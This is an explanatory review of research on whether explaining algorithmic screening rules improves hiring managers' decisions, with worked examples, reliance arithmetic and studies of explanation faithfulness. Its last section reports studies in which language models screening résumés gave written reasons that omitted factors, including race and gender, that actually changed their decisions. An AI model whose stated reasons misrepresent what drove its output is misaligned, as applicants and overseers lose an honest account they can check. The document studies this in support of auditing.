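# Whether making algorithmic decision rules transparent improves the decisions of HR managers and other users

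## Screening rules, forms of explanation and what counts as a better decision

Employers use algorithms to score, rank and recommend job applicants, but in most firms a person still makes the final choice. That person often sees a number or a coloured flag with little explanation of how the algorithm produced it. Lawmakers, the writers of ethics guidelines and many researchers favour transparency because they expect managers to decide better when they are told how the algorithm works. Whether transparency has this effect depends on what the manager sees and on what "better" means, and studies differ on both.

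### What a screening algorithm does and where the manager enters

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides hiring into sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (cutting the pool to a manageable size), selection (interviews and offers) and evaluation (assessing people once they are in the job). A screening algorithm cuts the pool by using a decision rule, which turns information about each applicant, such as a CV, questionnaire answers, a recorded video interview or play in an assessment game, into a score, a ranking or a recommendation.

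Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe a screening rule in use in unusual detail. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that went through a single vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in the vendor's database. The employer influences the rule mainly by choosing those employees. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 becomes "recommend". Some clients see two categories, recommended or not, while others see a red, yellow and green code or five tiers.

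The average position in these records drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. The models declined to recommend 41.8 per cent of applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues treat that as equivalent to rejection because a hiring manager is unlikely to look further. So in high-volume hiring the manager mostly judges people the rule has already recommended, and explaining those recommendations cannot help the manager find a good applicant they never see. Managers can look further down the ranking when the pool is smaller. The same paper cites earlier work in which employers short-listed between 18 and 31 per cent of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking.

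Recruiters do not always notice how much AI tools have shaped a hiring decision before they make it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI, and nearly all felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. Yet AI tools had often drafted the job criteria, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised the interviews. One recruiter saw no need to double-check whom her filter removed. Another "almost blindly" advanced to interview the 15 per cent of candidates that a bot had approved, and still felt in control. A sample of 22 volunteers cannot establish how common this is, but it gives a reason to check whether the inputs to any screening rule are themselves the output of another system.

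### One rule, worked through

A rule small enough to compute by hand makes the forms of explanation easy to compare. Suppose an employer marks each applicant from 0 to 100 on a work sample (a short piece of the job itself), a structured interview (the same questions for everyone, marked against a rubric) and experience, and combines the marks like this:

score = 0.5 × work sample + 0.3 × structured interview + 0.2 × experience

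The algorithm recommends an invitation at 70 or above. Two people apply.

| | Weight | A's mark | A's points | B's mark | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Structured interview | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 80 | 24 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 90 | 18 |
| Score | | | **66** | | **72** |

The algorithm recommends B and rejects A. A manager who invites A or rejects B makes an override. Unexplained advice gives the manager only the result, such as "A: 66, do not invite", without showing that A beat B by 20 marks on the most heavily weighted criterion. Explained advice gives the same recommendation with some account of the rule or the result.

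A global explanation describes the whole rule, which here consists of the three criteria, their weights and the cut-off. A manager can use it to compute any applicant's score. The manager can also object to the rule itself, for instance because ten marks on the work sample count as much as 25 on experience.

Local explanations cover one output. A feature attribution gives the contribution of each piece of information to A's score, and the simplest version is the column of points (40, 18 and 8). All three are positive, so they do not show what held A back. To show that, the designer needs a reference point. Compared with an imaginary applicant who has 70 on everything and therefore scores 70, A gains 5 points on the work sample, loses 3 on the interview and loses 6 on experience. Compared with B, A gains 10, loses 6 and loses 10. Experience looks like a much bigger handicap in the second comparison,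 even though the rule and A's information are the same.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, A would reach 70 with an experience score of 60. This explanation is short and shows the manager how close A is to the threshold. But a work sample score of 88 or an interview mark of just over 73 would also be enough, so there are several possible explanations. A manager who reads only the one about experience might reasonably conclude that the employer values experience highly, although it carries the least weight of the three criteria.

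### Readable rules, post hoc explanations and accuracy figures

The worked rule is an interpretable model, meaning a person can read it and compute it directly. Many rules in use are not interpretable. Langer and König's review of algorithms in personnel work, *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity*, gives the example of software that evaluates video interviews. One component extracts words, tone of voice and facial movement, frame by frame. Another, typically a neural network, adjusts its internal weights to learn from past applicants which combinations go with good ratings. Those weights do not correspond to anything a person would call a criterion, so publishing them would not help anyone.

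For such rules, developers produce post hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts made after the fact. On the screen, these look just like explanations of the worked rule and take the same forms. Langer and König's hiring examples include a display of the most influential inputs, a message that certain applicants failed because they did not answer question 2, and a statement that one more year of experience would have brought an invitation. A manager can check "0.2 × 40 = 8" by hand, but a post hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that can misrepresent the first.

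Langer and König, following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, attribute opacity to complexity, illiteracy and intent. Even a linear regression is opaque to someone with no training in statistics, so a manager may not understand a rule described as "interpretable". Vendors or employers may also keep a readable rule secret to stop competitors from copying it or applicants from gaming it.

Accuracy figures differ from explanations of individual scores. A manager who is told that "eight in ten of the people this rule recommended did well in the job" has a reason to rely on the rule in general, but does not learn why A scored 66 or whether A might be an exception. In hiring, the usual figure is validity, the correlation between a selection score and later job performance, which employers estimate in validity studies. If an experiment introduces an explanation and an accuracy figure together, researchers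 cannot tell which of them changed people's decisions.

### The case for transparency

Reasons let a manager check a judgement in a way that a bare score does not, according to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023), which is critical of the standard approach. A user who agrees with a recommendation can see whether it rests on similar reasons to their own, and a user who disagrees can inspect the reasons and perhaps improve on their first judgement.

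Suppose the application form counted only full-time posts, but A had spent years in part-time ones and should have had an experience mark of 60. A manager who sees only the total of 66 has no reason to check it, but one who also sees that experience brought A only 8 of a possible 20 points may compare that with the CV, correct the mark and arrive at 70. Transparency can also help managers use knowledge that the rule leaves out. If A has already run the software that the team is about to adopt, a manager who knows the three criteria can see that none of them covers this and can give A credit for it. Without knowing the criteria, the same manager might reward B's long career a second time, when it already accounts for 18 points of the score.

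Managers also need reasons to give when they have to justify a rejection to the applicant, a superior or a court. Langer and König call this the explainer role and pair it with a sustainer role, monitoring the system over time for unfair results or drift. Opacity undermines both roles. They also cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found more agreement on transparency than on any other principle. European data-protection law already requires some information about the logic of automated decisions.

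Managers are not the only people asking for transparency, however, and the others want different things from it. In Langer and König's account:

- Users, such as HR managers, want good decisions made efficiently. Reasons can help them trust the system to the right degree, but reading reasons takes time.
- Applicants want to judge whether the process was fair. More information does not always please them, and in some studies it has made their reactions worse.
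- Employers and vendors need enough transparency to satisfy the law and to check that a system fits company strategy. They also have trade secrets, and reason to fear that applicants who know the criteria will play to them.
- Developers want technical detail, so that they can find faults and update the system as jobs and applicant pools change.
- Regulators, a group in which Langer and König include works councils and lawyers, want to audit systems and establish who is accountable.

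An explanation that satisfies an auditor may therefore not improve a shortlist. Langer and König observe that developers had built most technical explanation methods for their own purposes, and that there was practically no research on the effects of these methods in management at the time of writing. Their paper is a conceptual review, so it offers managers an argument that has been little tested. The benefit of an explanation depends on people weighing the reasons it gives, and *Explainable AI is Dead* argues from empirical evidence that people do not pay careful attention to those reasons.

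### Decision quality and its three baselines

Decision quality means how well decisions achieve their intended outcome and how fairly the errors fall across groups. In screening, the errors are inviting someone who would do badly in the job and rejecting someone who would do well. Fairness needs a separate check because a good average can hide disparities. In the pymetrics records, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in about one in ten. A gap in selection rates does not prove that the rejections were mistakes, but it can help an employer decide which positions to check for them.

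How much explanations appear to improve decisions depends on what they are compared with. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. People working alone got 46 per cent right, those who also saw a simulated AI's recommendation without an explanation got 68 per cent, and those who saw a recommendation with an explanation got 74 per cent.

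People given explained advice scored 28 points higher than people deciding alone, but the latter did worse than coin-tossing would on a yes-or-no question. The comparison with unexplained advice isolates the effect of explaining, and there the gain was 6 points. This is a rough estimate because only 19 people saw unexplained advice, though the researchers report that a replication gave the same main results. Explained advice brought no gain over the algorithm alone, which the researchers had built to be right 75 per cent of the time. A participant who copied every recommendation would have done about as well as those given explanations.

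Across the wider literature, whether combining people with AI improves decisions depends on the baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found "human augmentation" on average, meaning that a person with AI beat the person alone, but no "human-AI synergy", which would require the pair to beat both the person and the AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise on newer experiments and found that the pair scored 0.53 standard deviations above the person alone and 0.35 below the better of the two working separately. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis is closer to the case of a screening score. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer collection included a measurement of the AI alone, and without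 one it is impossible to tell whether the human contribution helped or hurt.

### Why trust, satisfaction and acceptance are different things

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that earlier experiments on explanations had concentrated on interpretability, trust and users' preferences, with little attention to how well people decided. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, lists trust, satisfaction and perceived fairness as responses to the system, separately from measures of the decision task.

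Users' trust and preferences should be measured separately from the accuracy of their decisions, because users may prefer a form of explanation that lets more errors through. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, some explanations listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and others showed four similar meals whose fat content the AI knew. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63 per cent preferred that version. When the AI was wrong, however, they reached the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent with the similar meals. When it was right, they did about equally well with either format.

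Acceptance, the share of recommendations that people follow, has a similar defect. A manager who follows every recommendation has an acceptance rate of 100 per cent whether the rule is excellent or worthless. Trust and acceptance are relevant to whether managers use a tool at all, which matters to the employer who paid for it, but they are evidence about quality only if someone also records whether the advice was right.

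### Outcomes that nobody sees

In hiring, that record is hard to get. Suppose the manager follows both recommendations. B joins, and after a year or so a supervisor rates B's work. A goes elsewhere, and the employer never learns whether the rejection was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes can be studied. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, warn against counting a missing outcome as a failure or treating agreement with recruiters as proof that a recommendation is correct. Recruiters disagree with one another, and their judgements may reflect past inequities.

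The missing cases also make the remaining ones unrepresentative. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes a hiring manager biased against Black applicants. Fewer of them are hired, so there are fewer outcomes to learn from. Those who are hired have met a higher standard, so an algorithm trained on their records will predict higher productivity for Black applicants the more biased the manager was. This result depends on a particular model of bias and need not hold in a given firm, but it means that nobody can assume in which direction the missing data skews predictions.

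Researchers have found partial ways around the missing outcomes for rejected applicants. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm, where they could see hiring outcomes only for interviewed applicants. They compared interviewed applicants with high and low algorithmic scores. They estimated outcomes for everyone else from interviewed applicants with similar CVs, which works only if the screeners used no information missing from the data. They also used the firm's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient screeners. They estimated from similar CVs that the firm would have hired 32 per cent of the people chosen by a conventional algorithm, against 10 per cent of those its own screeners chose. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a more direct method, a field experiment in hiring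 software engineers in which an algorithm overrode experienced screeners' choices at random, so that some people they would have turned down went forward.

Both studies use a proxy for job performance that depends on human decisions. The software company had trained its algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews, and Li and colleagues mainly measure whether the firm hired the person. They had job ratings for only a small subset of those hired, and Fabris and colleagues point out that stereotypes can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Researchers often study explanations on tasks far removed from hiring, largely because those tasks have answers that can be measured independently of anyone's choice, such as the fat content of a plate of food.

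## The arithmetic of following and overriding advice

On a yes-or-no decision, a manager who has an algorithm's recommendation can be right in two ways: by following good advice or by overriding bad advice. An explanation may make one of these more common and the other rarer. Its effect on decision quality then depends on the size of each change and on how often good and bad advice turn up. If a stands for the algorithm's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which it recommends the right thing, then

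accuracy = a × P(follow | advice right) + (1 − a) × P(override | advice wrong)

The first probability is the share of right recommendations that the manager follows, and any shortfall from 100 per cent is under-reliance. The second is the share of wrong recommendations that the manager overrides, and any shortfall from 100 per cent is over-reliance. The formula works only for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. A manager who sorts applicants into five tiers can reject a wrong tier and still pick another wrong one.

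Adding an explanation does not change a, since the algorithm recommends the same people as before. The explanation can affect decisions only by changing the two probabilities. An employer who replaces a complex rule with an interpretable model may change all three numbers, so the employer cannot credit the result to transparency alone.

### Four managers and one algorithm

Suppose a manager decides on 1,000 applicants using an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time, so that 800 of its recommendations are right and 200 are wrong. The table compares a baseline manager with three who each react differently to an explanation.

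| | Follows right advice | Overrides wrong advice | Right decisions per 1,000 | Accuracy | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 30% | 760 + 60 | 82% | 90% |
| More deference | 98% | 27% | 784 + 54 | 83.8% | 93% |
| Better discernment | 95% | 45% | 760 + 90 | 85% | 87% |
| More confident overriding | 85% | 40% | 680 + 80 | 76% | 80% |

The explanation reassures the deferential manager. Average accuracy rises by 1.8 points, but the manager catches six fewer of the algorithm's mistakes. An employer who keeps a manager in the process to check the algorithm therefore has a weaker check. If the algorithm's mistakes fall mainly on one group of applicants, that group also bears most of the six additional uncaught mistakes.

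The discerning manager comes closest to what advocates of transparency hope for, catching 30 more mistakes than the baseline manager without giving up any good advice. The confident manager catches 80 mistakes, compared with the baseline's 60, but also overturns 120 correct recommendations and finishes four points below the algorithm alone. A study that measured only error-catching would still show an improvement over the baseline.

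The last column is the acceptance rate, which is below the baseline for both the most accurate manager and the least accurate one.

### The break-even

In this example, the advice is right four times as often as it is wrong. For every 1,000 decisions, following right advice one percentage point less often means eight fewer correct decisions, while overriding wrong advice one point more often adds two. The manager therefore has to gain four points on wrong advice to offset each point lost on right advice. The confident manager lost ten points on right advice and would have had to override 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations, rather than 40, to get back to 82 per cent correct decisions.

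An algorithm that is right a fraction a of the time makes a / (1 − a) right recommendations for every wrong one. This ratio is 1.5 to 1 for an algorithm that is right 60 per cent of the time and 9 to 1 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. An explanation that makes people more willing to override the algorithm therefore has to improve their ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones much more when the algorithm is good.

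Whether the manager improves on the algorithm alone is easier to work out, because only the overrides matter. The pair beats the algorithm if more than half of the overrides are right. The baseline manager therefore beats it, with 60 of 100 overrides right, and the confident manager does worse than it, with 80 of 200 right. Many people in experiments do not improve on the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a 2021 review of 53 articles. The person with an algorithm outperformed both the person alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of them.

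People can override an algorithm too often without distrusting it. In a study of how people use AI predictions in fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people under-responded to the AI more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. An explanation that only raises confidence in the algorithm would leave most of that under-response uncorrected.

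These calculations count every error equally, which an employer may not want to do. McLaughlin and Spiess allow a bad hire and a missed good applicant to have different costs. If correcting a wrong recommendation saved the employer four times as much as overriding a right one cost, the break-even ratio in the example would fall from 4:1 to 1:1. That could happen if most of the algorithm's mistakes were recommendations to hire people who would do serious damage in the job.

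### What an explanation can add to facts the manager already has

The formula does not settle why an explanation should change either probability. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach this through decision theory, which values information by how much it improves the decisions someone can make with it. They begin with an ideal reasoner, who knows how every combination of facts and algorithmic output relates to the true outcome and always chooses the option with the best expected result. In hiring, the facts would be the applicant's file and the outcome would be performance in the job. If R is the expected quality of this reasoner's decisions, then

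R(facts, output, explanation) = R(facts, output)

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the facts and the output, because the algorithm's designer computed it from them. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information cannot increase what it reveals about the outcome. For example, applicant A in the worked rule has marks of 80, 60 and 40. A reasoner who has those marks learns nothing more about A from the points 40, 18 and 8, which are the same marks multiplied by fixed weights. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the algorithm's inputs does not need its recommendation either.

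Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people fall short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which they might:

- Some people cannot easily work out what the facts imply. A manager with a 12-page file may get more out of it if a feature attribution points to the three entries that mattered most.
- Others have sound beliefs but act on them erratically. An explanation can help them judge whether this particular recommendation is likely to be right, for instance by showing that the algorithm relied on something they know to be irrelevant.

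In the second case, the manager learns about the model rather than the applicant. The ideal reasoner has this knowledge from the start, but an actual manager usually does not. To judge the algorithm's reasons, the manager still needs some idea of what predicts success in the job or how reliable the algorithm is. Guo and colleagues conclude that someone with neither would need a direct statement, such as the probability that the recommendation is correct.

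Their framework defines three quantities that a researcher can estimate. Suppose that an employer who treated all applicants alike would make the right decision 60 per cent of the time, and that the best possible use of the files would raise this to 85 per cent. The 25-point difference is the theoretic value of explanation, a ceiling that depends on the task and is the same for every explanation. Now suppose that an ideal reasoner who saw only the managers' present decisions, and not the files, could reach 75 per cent. The remaining 10 points are the human-complementary value, the part of the files' information that the managers' decisions do not yet reflect. The behavioural value, which is measured by experiment, is people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. A gain of 3 points would be 12 per cent of the theoretic value but 30 per cent of the human-complementary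 value.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two published experiments. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. A heatmap highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Without explanations, participants' decisions had captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so there was much room for improvement.

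A third group in the same experiment saw a heatmap that highlighted words at random, and accuracy still rose by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, yet the interval overlaps with the one for the real heatmap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanation. If the highlights made people more willing to follow advice that was better than their own judgement, that would be enough to produce the benefit, as with the second manager in the table. The accuracy figures alone are not sufficient to confirm that this happened.

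In the second experiment, participants decided whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, raised accuracy by 0 to 1 point for books and lowered it by 0 to 2 points for beers. Guo and colleagues estimated that nearly all of these explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable by reading it. Testing people on the task without explanations would have predicted this result, and an employer could run the same kind of test before paying for an explanation feature.

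The estimates of potential value are less certain than the measured effects. Guo and colleagues had to group similar texts to estimate what an ideal reasoner could do, and for the hotel reviews they had to regenerate the explanations because the original dataset did not include them.

### Information that only the manager has

Managers often have information about an applicant that the algorithm lacks, and using it can lead to good overrides. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of such information with professional radiologists. Contextual information that the AI lacked improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average.

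Private information helps only if the person combines it properly with the advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of AI help as depending on what the AI adds to the person's existing knowledge and how well the person combines the two. One possible error is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. A manager who rewards applicant B's long career on top of B's score makes this mistake.

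In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) studied another bad habit, which they call naïve advice-weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm does not.

An invented retail example shows the harm in always splitting the difference with an algorithm. The algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products, while a store manager's initial estimate is 80 for each. The manager also knows that a promotion will add 40 units to the first product's sales, so the manager raises that estimate to 120. The algorithm has no data on promotions. Sales turn out to be 140 and 100. If the manager splits the difference, the predictions are 110 for the first product and 90 for the second. The first stays too close to the algorithm's prediction,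 and the second departs from it for no good reason. The better method is to start from the algorithm's 100, add 40 for the promotion, and leave the other prediction alone.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, online participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. The researchers confirmed the averaging habit and found that it increased prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In the second, they told participants which inputs the algorithm used (feature transparency). Participants became better at judging when and how far to depart from the algorithm, and their error fell by 25 per cent. In the third, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's figure, and error fell by 34 per cent.

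Feature transparency is a limited form of global explanation. It lists the algorithm's inputs but gives no weights and no reasons for any single output, so a vendor can offer it even for a rule that nobody can interpret. It shows users what the algorithm has already counted and what it has missed, which is the distinction that matters when deciding whether to override it. However, the participants here were predicting product demand and held information of known value. A hiring manager's "private information" may be a vague impression from a conversation, and a list of inputs would not show whether that impression predicts anything.

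### A hiring game with divided information

McLaughlin and Spiess built a hiring task in which the value of the participants' information and the algorithm's was known exactly. Participants made 25 decisions about invented applicants and could earn a bonus for a correct one. They were told which role each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, one of five. All the Engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of those for Sales and 40 per cent of those for Communications. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

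The researchers recruited participants online and kept 1,083 after screening out those who failed questions about the task. About 120 were a control group that received no recommendations, and roughly 240 went into each of four arms. The Predictive rule recommended whatever was most often right for each personality type. The Complementary rule ignored Engineering applicants, assuming people could handle those themselves, and recommended whatever was most often right for the other two roles. The two Triage rules were versions of these that gave no recommendation for two of the personality types.

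| Arm | Correct decisions | Departures from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69.5% | n/a |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary Triage | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Everyone who received recommendations also saw an explanation of the rule behind them, so the experiment can compare rules but cannot isolate the effect of explaining them. It does show that the most accurate algorithm need not be the best adviser. The Predictive group only matched what the participants or the algorithm could have achieved alone, while the other three groups did better.

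The Predictive rule was right in 76 per cent of cases. Given how often participants departed from it and how accurate they were, the accuracy formula implies that they followed about 87 per cent of its right recommendations and overrode about 41 per cent of its wrong ones, so good and bad overrides almost cancelled out. The Complementary rule was right in only 72 per cent of cases, because it advised against one personality type in which three applicants out of five were good. But many of its mistakes concerned Engineering applicants, whom participants knew to be good. They followed about 89 per cent of its right recommendations and overrode about 63 per cent of its wrong ones. Participants therefore made more accurate decisions with the Complementary rule, even though it was four points less accurate than the Predictive rule, because its mistakes were easier to see.

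Participants still performed well below the ideal. With the Complementary Triage rule, an ideal reasoner would have made one mistake in 25, but participants made about five and did no better than with the simpler Complementary rule. McLaughlin and Spiess take this as a sign that complexity makes rules less effective. The control group could have scored 76 per cent using the role alone, but it scored lower, apparently because people hired in proportion to the odds. Hiring 60 per cent of the Sales applicants at random gives the right decision for about 52 per cent of them, compared with about 60 per cent for hiring them all.

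Employers would find the Complementary rule hard to copy because it relied on the game's designers knowing which applicants were good and what participants could see. McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from managers' past mistakes instead, so that the algorithm gives a recommendation only where managers deciding alone have been wrong often enough for the opposite recommendation to help. This requires data on outcomes for rejected applicants, which employers rarely have.

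The game also depended on participants knowing what their algorithm did. Of the 961 who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong. The advantages of the better-designed rules were larger among those who answered every question correctly, and mostly not statistically significant among the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess see this as support for the view that people must understand an algorithm to improve on it. But they did not assign understanding at random, and more attentive participants may simply have done better at both the questions and the hiring.

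## Whether the explanation matches the rule and whether managers understand it

An explanation helps a manager judge a recommendation only if it is faithful, meaning it describes what the algorithm actually did, and the manager understands it correctly. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, many participants misunderstood their algorithm even though the explanations were accurate by design. Employers who buy a screening tool have an additional problem, because the tool's explanations may be wrong.

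### How a post hoc explanation can mislead

One common way to build a post hoc explanation is to vary an applicant's details slightly, record how the score changes, and fit a short formula to the results. The manager sees this formula, but the original rule still produces the recommendations.

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A screening rule rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year and accepts everyone else. The developer's explanation tool has no information about gaps, but it does have each applicant's experience mark, and people with long gaps tend to have low marks. The 100 applicants divide like this:

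| | Experience below 50 | Experience 50 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of more than a year (rejected) | 36 | 4 |
| No such gap (accepted) | 6 | 54 |

The tool reports that the rule rejects applicants whose experience mark is below 50. This description matches the rule's decision for 90 of the 100 applicants, although the rule never uses the experience mark. For 36 of the 40 rejected applicants, the description correctly predicts the rejection but gives the manager a wrong reason for it. A manager who values experience will probably accept those rejections, but might have objected on learning that the rule penalised career breaks, especially if many of them were parental leave.

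*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the output, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. The explanation about experience is both incomplete and unsound.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no post hoc explanation can match the original rule in every case. If one did, it would be the rule, and nobody would need the complex version. An explanation that agrees with the rule in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are. Rudin concludes that the user cannot trust the explanation and therefore cannot trust the rule either. The conclusion about the rule goes too far for hiring, since an employer may have a good validity study that supports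 the rule without explaining it. But the doubt about the explanation is enough to undermine its use for checking individual recommendations.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that race still mattered after controlling for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call the journalists' model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation. Such a summary can alert an auditor to a difference between groups, but it does not establish how the rule calculated the scores.

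Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows an image classifier's heat maps for a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", because both show only which parts of the image the network used. A screening tool that highlights the employment history on a CV has the same weakness if the manager cannot tell whether that history counted for or against the applicant.

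### Using a readable rule instead, and what it costs

Rudin proposes instead using an interpretable model from the start, so that the explanation is the rule itself. Users can then see what the rule leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A short rule also gives people fewer chances to enter something incorrectly. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if 1 per cent of entries were wrong, more than half of the forms would contain a mistake. By the same arithmetic, a rule with three inputs would have mistakes on about 3 per cent of forms.

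Rudin calls it a myth that simple rules must be less accurate than complex ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or number of previous jobs. She reports that a list of three if-then rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought larger improvements. She adds that complex rules persist partly because a vendor who charges for each prediction could lose that income if customers could use a simple public rule.

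Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and energy, and she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Her argument is strongest for the kind of data an employer gets from scoring work samples and structured interviews. It is weaker for video interviews and free-text CVs, which someone must first turn into meaningful categories.

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimates how much profit a retailer loses by using a simple rule to target customers. In 2003 a shop selling mainly electronics mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. This randomization let Zhang estimate the profit from any rule for choosing recipients, including rules the shop had never used. He required the readable rule to fit into one sentence and to be the complete rule, with no hidden weights. The best three-condition rule he found selects customers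 who bought a lot at Christmas but did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

| Rule for choosing who gets the coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Send it to everyone | $2.42 |
| Neural network, simplified afterwards to three conditions | $2.59 |
| Three conditions learned directly from the data | $2.80 |
| Best neural network | $3.03 |

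The readable rule earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less per customer than the best neural network. Zhang found no statistically significant difference in profit "after three clauses", and he says simple rules performed well here because customers varied little in how they responded to the coupon. He expects complex models to have a larger advantage where people differ more or the dataset is bigger. The 7.5 per cent is lost profit on a mailing campaign, so it cannot be converted into a number of extra hiring mistakes.

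The table also supports Rudin's preference for starting with a simple rule. Simplifying the neural network gave a less profitable rule than learning three conditions directly. However, the two-step method had to divide its training data further, which may explain some of the difference.

The neural network and the directly learned rule earned similar profits but disagreed about 24 per cent of customers, with each choosing about 12 per cent whom the other left out. An employer who replaced a complex screening rule with a readable one might likewise lose little in average quality but reject many people whom the complex rule would have accepted.

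### Reasons written by language models

Some screening tools ask a language model to read a CV and write a recommendation with reasons. The reasons are easy to read, but the model generates them in the same way as the rest of its answer, and they may not describe what determined the recommendation. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening by language models, checks whether the stated reasons are consistent with the résumé. Its methods section explains that passing this check does not show that the reasons are faithful to the model's internal computation. If a tool reports that an applicant "lacks project management experience", a manager can look for that experience in the CV, but cannot tell from the CV whether its absence affected the recommendation.

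Researchers can test whether an explanation matches the rule by changing one detail, running the model again and comparing the decisions. If the decision changes consistently with the detail, the detail mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined a model in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 per cent more often. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's written reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

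Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden factors. One language model read a few of the applications and suggested details that might influence a decision. The system then wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail strengthened and one with it weakened or removed, and asked the model under test to decide on both. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the two versions received different decisions. Mentioning a fact from the CV counted as citing it only if the model gave it as a reason.

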